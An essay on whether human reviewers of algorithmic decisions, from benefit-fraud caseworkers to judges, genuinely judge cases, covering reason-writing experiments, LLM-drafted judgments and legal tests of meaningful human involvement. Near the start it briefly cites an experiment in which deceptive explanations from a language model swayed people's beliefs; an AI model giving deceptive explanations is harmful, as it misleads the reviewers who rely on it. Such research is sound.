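Suppose a caseworker is reviewing a fraud flag. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong and would spend an hour to prevent an error, so she is willing to spend six minutes checking. If it takes ten minutes to work out from the file who lives in the flat, she will approve the flag without checking. An explanation that names the suspected second adult and gives the landlord's number could cut the check to four minutes, and then she would call him. But if the explanation also included a persuasive paragraph that lowered her estimate to 5 percent, she would be willing to spend only three minutes and would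 not call.

An explanation can therefore help by lowering c and mislead by lowering p without good reason. The same explanation can do both, which may be why experiments that test "explanations" as a single category produce mixed results. People's confidence in an explanation does not reliably indicate which effect is stronger. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

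A label may also change how readily a reviewer intervenes. In a 2026 study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when a label attributed it to AI. The label contained no information about the pupil's work, but it may have made the mark seem more objective or made the teachers feel less responsible for it. In the Dutch school board experiments, however, civil servants were less willing to follow an algorithm than a human consultant.

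Reviewers can also fail to intervene when a correction would help most. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online prediction task with 292 participants, some of whom could adjust the recommendation they received. These participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. A recommendation looks far off only to someone who already has a rough idea of the right answer, which the Allegheny screeners could form from the family's records.

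### What an explanation of a flag could contain

These findings suggest that the explanation on a caseworker's screen should name a fact and its source, for example "The address register has listed a second adult since November", so that she can check whether the fact is still true. An explanation such as "The claimant's history is consistent with an undeclared partner" gives her nothing to look up, and she could copy it straight into her decision.

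But a reviewer can check every factor in an explanation and still miss the error. Every factor listed below the flag in Marta's file was in the records. A caseworker who confirmed them all might trust the flag more than before, without opening the landlord's letter.

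## Experiments on reasons written by judges

A caseworker can copy her reasons from the explanation on her screen, but many rules require reviewers to write their own. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding the default, and Wisconsin's have to state grounds that support a sentence without the COMPAS score. Having to justify a decision might make a judge think harder before she makes it, or she might decide as she would have anyway and then write a respectable justification.

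Judges who believe that writing makes them think say that some opinions "won't write", meaning that a judge tries to justify her intended result on paper, finds that she can't, and changes it. The American judge Patricia Wald wrote in 1995 that this was not so unusual. But judges remember these cases and have no reason to notice the bad decisions they justified easily, so their experience can't show how well writing reasons catches bad decisions.

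Researchers have tested whether writing reasons makes judges less likely to be influenced by irrelevant facts. They gave judges an invented case, sometimes with an added fact that should make no difference to the result, and checked whether the fact changed decisions less when judges wrote reasons. These experiments did not include a recommendation from a computer, so they are evidence about the effect of writing reasons in general. A wrong fraud flag may not influence people in quite the same way as an irrelevant fact.

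### The robbery victim who took a bribe

Zhuang Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, asked sitting Chinese judges to decide the case of a Ms Long. Three men smashed her car windows, took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, and excessive self-defence, which meant a manslaughter conviction, and then give a sentence.

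About half of the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which had no bearing on whether she had acted in self-defence.

Liu first reported the study in his dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), which gives results for 145 judges from Zhejiang province. One group decided straight away. A second group first wrote down the legal and factual grounds for acquittal and for conviction. A third had to wait a minute before deciding. The table shows the average sentence in years.

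| Procedure | Judges | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided straight away | 51 | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Wrote reasons first | 46 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Waited a minute first | 41 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Judges who decided straight away gave Ms Long more than a year extra for being corrupt. Writing reasons first and the pause each removed about three quarters of that, but the estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for the effect of writing, calculated from the dissertation's standard error, runs from a two-year reduction in the gap to a very small increase. The interval for the pause is wider.

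The results for verdicts are less clear than those for sentences. Among judges who decided straight away, 71 percent convicted Ms Long when they knew about the bribe and 56 percent when they did not. That gap disappeared among judges who wrote reasons, but it was 14 points among those who only waited. With 20 to 30 judges in each group, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

If waiting a minute really helps as much as writing, writing may help mainly because it takes time. Judges who could decide straight away took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who had to write took 322. Those who waited or wrote were also less confident in their decisions, at about 65 percent compared with 72 percent for the others. Liu takes this as a sign that second thoughts were competing with a first instinct. Another possibility is that listing the arguments for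 both sides showed judges that the case was close.

Liu used a second case to check whether slowing judges down also made them ignore relevant facts about the defendant. In this case, a restaurant worker whose wages were three months late stole money from his colleagues. Some judges read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added about a year whether judges decided straight away, wrote reasons or waited. So the judges continued to respond to a relevant fact, as individual judgement requires, while an irrelevant one lost most of its influence. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the theft case Liu only asked them to say why their sentence was appropriate, not to argue both sides.

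Most reviewers who have to give reasons do not argue both sides either. Owen decided to stop the payment, then wrote a paragraph in favour of doing so. Liu's results for Ms Long therefore apply more to a procedure that agencies could adopt than to the one they usually have.

### Reasons before the verdict and after it

Another experiment in the dissertation comes closer to Owen's paragraph, because every judge wrote reasons and only the order of reasons and verdict varied. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 65 percent ordered full compensation. Of the 44 who gave the verdict first, 32 percent did, and the rest adjusted the amount. A difference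 this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

Whether judges wrote their reasons before or after deciding affected their decisions, which suggests that writing reasons does more than justify a decision already made. Judges who wrote first seem not to have committed themselves yet, and some seem to have decided differently as a result.

Liu describes their decisions as more law-abiding, but that does not obviously make them better. The man's poverty and his wife's labour are facts about his case, and a judge who reduces the award because of them may be exercising mercy rather than giving in to a bias. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on hard cases of this kind, where the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair to the parties. Katz, summarising the results for Bar-Ilan University, says that judges who write justifications lean towards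 the formal rule and away from discretion based on fairness.

Having to write reasons could improve a reviewer's decisions or make them worse. It might stop Petra from signing flags on people who move often, because she would struggle to find a rule that makes moving suspicious in itself. But it might also discourage Marta from asking for documents before she stops a payment. "She has small children and the rent is due on Friday" is a good reason to ask first, but it looks weak on a form with a field for the applicable regulation.

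Part of the effect may also have little to do with weighing arguments. In another of Liu's cases, he rewrote the lawyers' arguments in heavier legal language without adding any information, and the share of judges who convicted fell from 69 to 44 percent. In a third, answering a difficult question about an unrelated legal definition first also seemed to shift judges' decisions, although the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance. Perhaps writing reasons works partly by reminding judges that they are doing law, a benefit that a caseworker with no legal training might not get. Telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously made no detectable difference.

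### What the written reasons leave out

Judges' written reasons seldom reveal improper influences on their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by up to 45 percent depending on who the defendant was, according to Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

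How do judges fill the gap? Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied this with Chinese judges. In one case a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and judges awarded the tenant more if they had read that the landlord was a man of poor moral character. Across their cases, Liu and Li found that influenced judges justified their results by:

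- interpreting vague standards and legal concepts to suit the result;
- adjusting whether a legal rule applied to the case;
- finding or denying that one event caused another, or that someone could have foreseen it;
- drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

Ms Long's case would give a judge room to do all of this. Chinese law excuses someone who injures or kills a robber while the robbery is still going on. A judge who disliked her could hold that the robbery ended when the men drove off, that anyone who drives at a motorcycle can foresee a death, and that she was angry rather than frightened. A judge who sympathised could say that a robbery continues until the robbers get away, and that she only meant to stop them. These are all ordinary legal arguments, and some judges who knew nothing of any bribe would make them sincerely. Liu and Li could detect the improper influence only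 because they compared groups of judges who had read different versions of the case.

Katz found the same omission in a study of 339 legal practitioners. In one case, they had to decide whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers, and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected their decisions in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons never mentioned the fact that had caused it. Telling them to focus on the plain meaning of the legal text reduced the bias more than telling them to consider what the lawmakers intended or what policy was best. But this method also limits what a decision-maker may consider, so it doesn't help when the relevant fact lies outside the text.

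An influence that judges leave out of their reasons can still be a good one. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. When Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) watched Chinese judges work through a realistic case, the judges spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and usually read the cases first. Precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly, but they rarely mentioned it. If a judge learns from a sensible earlier ruling and leaves it out because the rules forbid citing it, the reasons are incomplete, but the decision may still be good.

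### How a rationalising judge can be sincere

The legal scholar Dan Simon offers an explanation, usually called coherence-based reasoning, that doesn't assume these judges knew what had swayed them and hid it. He argues that as a judge weighs the evidence to reach a verdict, her view of the evidence also changes to fit the verdict she is leaning towards. The evidence for that verdict starts to look stronger and the evidence against it weaker, which makes her lean further. *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments by Engel (2022), describes how this continues until the evidence forms a consistent story that is good enough to meet the standard of proof.

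A toy version shows how much difference a small push can make. Suppose a caseworker gives each item in the benefit file a number, positive if it suggests that the claimant lives alone and negative if it suggests that she doesn't. Her leaning is the total. In each round she reconsiders the items and moves every number by half of her current leaning:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × leaning

At the start, the items add up to +0.1, so she leans slightly towards paying. A fraud flag that counts for −0.2 would make her lean slightly against paying. The table shows what happens after three rounds.

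| Item | At the start | After three rounds, no flag | After three rounds, with the flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord's letter | +0.4 | +0.89 | −0.09 |
| Two large deposits | −0.1 | +0.39 | −0.59 |
| Three moves in two years | −0.2 | +0.29 | −0.69 |

Without the flag, the reviewer comes to think that even the moves favour the claimant, perhaps because someone who moves so often is probably moving by herself. With the flag, she counts even the landlord's letter slightly against the claimant, since only a person with something to hide would need one. In each case she now sees all the evidence as pointing one way, although it was almost evenly balanced at first. If she writes her reasons now, she will honestly report what she believes, but she won't need to mention the flag because it has already changed how she reads the other evidence.

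The numbers are invented, and the more careful models in this literature limit how far a weight can move. But the sincerity is well documented. Engel cites an experiment in which he and Andreas Glöckner randomly assigned people to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. The participants became partisan but believed they were impartial. Before Liu's Zhejiang judges left, they were asked how often their feelings influenced their decisions. Of those who responded, 73 percent said never or only in extreme circumstances.

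Judges need this way of thinking because evidence in court is usually incomplete and contradictory, and they could not decide a case without settling on a story. But the story feels equally solid whether it started from a good fact or a bad one.

The theory also suggests why Liu's writing task may have worked. A judge who has to set out the best case for both acquittal and conviction must weigh each item of evidence under both stories before settling on one. Asking only for reasons that support the result would not interrupt the process of settling on one story, and might speed it up.

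### Where writing reasons made little difference

Other experiments have been less encouraging, including one with almost the same instructions. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to professional and lay judges in Sweden. The judges read about an assault trial in which a witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and were asked whether this affected his credibility. Some first had to write why it would and why it would not.

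| | Number | Conviction irrelevant, no reasons written | Conviction irrelevant, reasons written first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional judges | 239 | 76% | 79% |
| Lay judges | 372 | 63% | 61% |

Zenker and colleagues put the probability that writing reasons helped at 87 percent for the professionals, which they call weak evidence, and at 38 percent for the lay judges. Professionals who had to write reasons were also less likely to appear in the results: 96 did, compared with 143 who only ticked a box. The more hurried ones may have thrown the questionnaire away.

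The Swedish result contradicts Liu's less than it seems to. Three quarters of the professional judges already thought the conviction irrelevant, so there was little bias to remove, whereas in Liu's experiment Ms Long's bribe nearly tripled her sentence. This doesn't explain why writing about the conviction didn't reduce bias among the lay judges, who gave it more weight.

Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, compared reason-giving with cost-benefit analysis, in which people have to identify and estimate what a policy would cost and what it would achieve. Their participants were a representative sample of ordinary Americans judging policies, so the study is a poor guide to trained officials. It tested three biases:

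| Bias | Giving reasons | Cost-benefit analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring a policy because one's own party proposed it | Almost no effect | Significant reduction |
| Ignoring how large the benefits are | Significant reduction | No clear effect |
| Choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | No clear effect | Helped mainly when combined with giving reasons |

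Of the three, partisanship probably resembles selective adherence most, and giving reasons barely reduced it. A loyal supporter can easily think of reasons for her party's policy, but to fill in a box for costs, she has to think of something that counts against it. Chen and Libgober note that people seemed to benefit from attempting the analysis, whether or not they did it correctly.

Judges may not need help with every bias. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, found that 253 sitting judges were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change and marijuana. But their politics did not affect how they interpreted ambiguous laws, as it did for laypeople and law students. Katz also cites a study of a routine car accident case in which irrelevant sympathies had no effect on 61 federal judges. The strongest effects come from close cases with a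 striking fact about one of the parties. That is a reason not to assume that every judge always rationalises, but close cases are also where people most want a human to decide.

### When someone else writes the reasons

Many judges tell a law clerk the result and have the clerk draft the reasons. In the last of his published studies, Liu imitated this arrangement and found that delegating the writing reinforced judges' biases, as the "won't write" theory would predict. A judge who delegates never gets stuck trying to write the reasons, and she receives a competent argument for the result she had already chosen.

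A court in Shenzhen, in southern China, now uses a language model to draft the reasons for its judgments. According to Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into a final judgment. This reverses the usual roles in automated decision-making, because the model supplies reasons for a result the judge has reached. The reasons also come after the decision, which is the order that did worse in the motorcyclist case.

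Liu and Li expect the sequence to amplify errors by strengthening what the judge already believes. But their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, which is a good reason to be cautious about reasoning from law clerks to language models. A model might help a judge by raising a point she had missed, or a poor draft might make her doubt the result. However, a judge is less likely to hear from a model than from a clerk that the argument doesn't work, and Liu told the HKU Bulletin (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

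Shenzhen's judges also have less time to reconsider each case. Court figures reported by Zheng (2026) show that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year and spends them all on cases, her time per case has fallen from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. Much of the time saved may have gone to typing that didn't require a judge, but Liu's experiments suggest that some of the thinking happens during the typing. The court plans to introduce the system in dozens more cities.

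The largest trial of AI in courts so far took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 sitting trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first got access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and only a general course on law and technology, and the control group got the course alone. Districts more exposed to judges with both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3 percent more at median exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of judges' writing rose slightly on a measure that relied on a language model.

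These are good results for a court system with more than two million pending cases, but they don't show whether the judges were thinking or rationalising. A well-written rationalisation would also score highly for quality, and a losing party who finds it convincing might be less likely to appeal. However, Mehmood and colleagues found that judges used the assistant mostly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Judges with the specific training used it more to improve and summarise text than to generate whole documents. A judge who writes her own reasons before asking a model to tidy them has already done what seemed to help in Liu's experiments.

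In July 2025 two U.S. federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT to help draft one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers spotted these errors because anyone can look up a quotation. They would have found it much harder to spot a problem in a draft that accurately cited real cases to support a result the judge had reached for other reasons.

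Courts and lawmakers have mostly responded to AI by reserving the decision for the judge. Liu Guixiang, a judge on China's Supreme People's Court, said that humans must make the final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). Under the Shenzhen court's guidelines, AI should not replace judges (AsiaNews, 2026, *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*). Italy's Law 132 of 2025 specifies that only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what order to make.

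In Judicature, a journal for the profession, one judge describes trying out a model to draft findings of fact. Under the Italian wording, a judge who did this would have to assess the evidence herself before adopting the draft. But a rule that reserves the decision to the judge may still let a model write the reasons. A judge in Shenzhen who picks a result in a few minutes and has a model justify it has made the decision herself, and the procedure does not require her to find out whether she could have written the reasons.

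## What the law counts as real human involvement

A rule that reserves the decision for a judge doesn't settle how much of the work she must do herself. Data protection law raises the same question about employers, lenders and public agencies. In the EU, Britain and California, people have extra rights when a computer makes an important decision about them, but those rights mostly disappear if a human was involved enough. An organisation can therefore reduce its duties by adding a reviewer, and courts and regulators have had to decide which reviewers count as real human involvement.

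### Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

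If a reviewer takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply, and the person affected can't use it to demand a second look. A lax definition of "real" would therefore deny this right to someone like the benefit claimant, even though nobody had judged her case.

European regulators state in guidelines they revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatic profiles without actually influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA judgment later extended Article 22 to a score on which a lender draws strongly. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch Senate, that ruling covers decisions that depend mainly on a score even when a human takes the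 final step.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle what counts as involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 2026) still described Article 22 as restricting decisions taken "without meaningful human involvement".

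### Uber and Ola drivers

A group of drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam because it had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

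The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained their qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Both courts considered the same review team, but the appeal court expected Uber to prove that the team did something. It also treated a conversation with the driver as a sign of real review, which makes sense if the reviewer is supposed to find facts the software lacks. For example, a driver accused of taking a detour to raise the fare may know that the police had closed the road.

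The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was simpler. The district court found that Ola's system, with no human involved, classified rides as invalid and deducted money from drivers' pay for them, so Article 22 applied.

Uber's latest dispute also concerns decisions that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, no human made. In August 2026 the authority fined the company €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber suspended accounts automatically when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

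Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent closures and that it removed only 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the company told reporters it stopped the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and the closures over ratings in 2022.

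*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Under the 2023 ruling, just looking at them would not have been enough to count as real human involvement.

### What the Dutch and British regulators expect

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, and they need a manageable workload and genuine authority to override it. The organisation must keep monitoring the process, including how often reviewers override the algorithm. The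 authority acknowledges in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that the guidance does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" under Article 22, or when it affects someone significantly enough for the article to apply.

The second gap matters for fraud flags. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted in its October advice that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have guarded against discrimination and a person meaningfully reviews the selected cases before there are consequences. But in the Dutch childcare office, a flag could delay a family's payment before any official had opened the file. Whether a delay of a few weeks counts as a "significant" effect probably depends on how close the family is to missing its rent.

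In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put the same words into the rules for police and other law enforcement bodies in the amended Data Protection Act, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

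The act also changed the rules for decisions with that label. Except where sensitive data such as health records are involved, British organisations can now usually make important decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention when asked. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, called this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

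Under the ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer must assess the decision while she can still change it, and must have the discretion and authority to do so. She needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and she must consider the data and factors behind the decision. These requirements apply to every person affected, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

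Designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions, and neither does merely entering the data. The loan officers in an earlier example, who edited an applicant's debts until the bank's software produced a passing rating, might not count as human reviewers because they had no authority to change the rating itself.

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO promised a final version for the summer, and a statutory code that courts will have to take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

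British and Dutch regulators illustrate human involvement with almost the same example, but their reviewers consider different information. In the ICO's version, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO says this is meaningful involvement. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of the Dutch guidance, the reviewer notices that the flagged employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The Dutch authority adds that a review may not count if the reviewer has no room to consider facts the algorithm left out. An HR manager who sees only the clocking-in times can check that the employee was late but can't find out why.

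### A definition based on better decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a more demanding approach in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The paper defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer who has full authority but overrides decisions at random does not meet this definition, because she makes the decisions worse. The paper does not interpret the law, so an organisation that falls short of its definition has not necessarily broken the law.

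The EDPS also wants organisations to presume that a decision is automated when reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. One of its examples is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of automation bias, since the decisions of Dane County's commissioners mostly matched recommendations they had not seen.

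*ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO's warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. A reviewer who agreed with every recommendation could still satisfy this test by showing how she assessed each one. But a file like Owen's also looks like evidence of assessment.

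### The AI Act and California's rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. A company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

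These duties apply however much the reviewer contributes, so a company can't avoid them by adding a person, as it can with Article 22. But Article 14 mainly covers what the system lets a reviewer do. A recruitment tool with a clear override button and a good manual could comply even if nobody ever pressed the button. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most tools used to make decisions about people. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

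California's privacy agency defines human involvement in regulations that took effect in January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new duties.

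An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency narrowed the rules considerably in 2025 by dropping that wording. A lender whose officers relied mainly on a credit score would have had to give applicants notice and other rights under the draft, but under the final version the lender avoids those duties if the officers also analyse the rest of the file.

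The table compares what each test requires.

| | 2018 EU guidelines | Dutch guidance | UK draft guidance | AI Act | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | To change the decision | Genuine power to override | To alter it before it applies | To disregard or reverse the output | To change the decision |
| Competence | Required, not specified | Adequate AI literacy | Training in logic, limits and risks | Understanding of limits and automation bias | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
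| Information | All relevant data | Factors beyond the system's inputs | Data and factors behind the decision | Enough to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information |
| Time | Not specified | Manageable workload | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Evidence of effect | Actual influence, no set proof | Monitoring, including override rates | Record of involvement | No proof that review changes decisions | No proof that review changes decisions |

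Every test requires the reviewer to have authority, which an organisation can grant on paper. The tests cover time for review in much less detail. They are weakest in requiring evidence that review changes decisions, although this requirement is the one most closely tied to whether reviewers judge each case.

Authority is still worth requiring. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Its members could not have corrected any grades, however well they understood it.

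### Recruiters and low-scoring candidates

The ICO reviewed recruitment at more than 30 British employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and clicked to select candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contradicts this, reporting that managers tended to concentrate on the highest scorers, were unlikely to look properly at low-scoring candidates, and in some cases did not intervene in those rejections at all. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals, 37 percent of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

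In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO says these rejections are solely automated. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a proper review, so one recruitment process can produce both human and automated decisions.

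Suppose the tool marks 100 candidates green, 300 red and none amber. The manager reads all the green applications, invites 40 people to interview and rejects the other 60. She rejects all 300 red candidates at a glance. If green means "invite" and red means "reject", she has overridden 60 percent of the green recommendations and none of the red ones. Her overall override rate is 15 percent, which an auditor might take as a sign of a thoughtful reviewer. In the consultation draft, the Dutch authority suggested counting overrides only as a starting point for investigation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Here the auditor would have to count them separately for each colour to see the difference.

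The manager works this way because it saves time. At five minutes per application, the green pile takes a little over eight hours, while both piles together take 33. Involving a human for every candidate, as the ICO requires, would add about three working days and remove much of the reason for buying the tool. The employer can instead admit that the red rejections are automated and give those candidates the legal safeguards, which the ICO explicitly allows.

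A glance would probably fail California's test as well, since the manager did not analyse the answers. The AI Act could lead to a different conclusion once its duties apply. The tool's maker may well have satisfied Article 14, because the tool displays every answer and lets the manager reverse any score. The employer might still fall short of Article 26 if it had assigned someone without the competence or support to oversee the tool, but a hurried glance alone would not prove that.

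The tests also give different results if the manager works harder. Suppose she spends five minutes on each red application and knows that red means a poor match, but has never learned how the tool calculates the rating or where the tool tends to go wrong. She would probably satisfy California's rules, because she can interpret the output, has analysed other information and can change the result. But she would fall short of the British draft guidance, under which she should understand the system's logic and limitations.

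If the employer trains her and she still rejects all 300, she meets the British criteria too. But a court following SCHUFA might find that her decisions drew so strongly on the colours that the scores themselves were automated decisions. Courts might not extend SCHUFA to a tool the employer runs itself, because that case concerned a score supplied by an outside company. The result would also depend on how she used the colours, which is hard to tell from the file. If she had rejected the same 300 people after reading their answers with the colours hidden, the scores would have made no difference. But if she read each red application looking for faults, as Owen did with the claimant's file, she would not have judged any of the applicants, even though she would have done everything the British and Californian rules visibly require.

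### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that better definitions can solve this problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws.

His first point is that the policies assume reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but in most research people struggle to do so, even when they get explanations. Requiring competent reviewers may not help much either. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, however experienced they were.

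If reviewers can't do what a policy expects of them, the policy makes a flawed system easier to defend. An agency can answer critics by saying that a human makes every decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame the caseworker who signed. The public gets a false sense of security, and nobody has to explain why the agency chose to use the system.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) writes that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. In its consultation draft, the Dutch data protection authority warned that a long list of questions about the reviewer can create tunnel vision and hide the possibility that the decision itself is unethical or that using an algorithm for it is morally problematic.

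Green proposes placing the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The invented benefits agency might get its evidence from a trial that included some deliberately wrong flags. If caseworkers caught only 10 of 100 false flags, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. The Dutch childcare office would have had trouble earlier, when justifying the system. It would have had to explain why it wanted to flag families for small errors when officials who found such errors could not set a proportionate bill.

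One reply to Green is that people can sometimes do what he says they can't. Allegheny's screeners investigated far more often when the displayed score was too low, and companies that could adjust a customer's credit limit reduced late payments. These findings count against treating all human review as hopeless. They are compatible with Green's proposal, which would allow human review where an agency has evidence that it works, and they are a reason to test reviewers in each setting.

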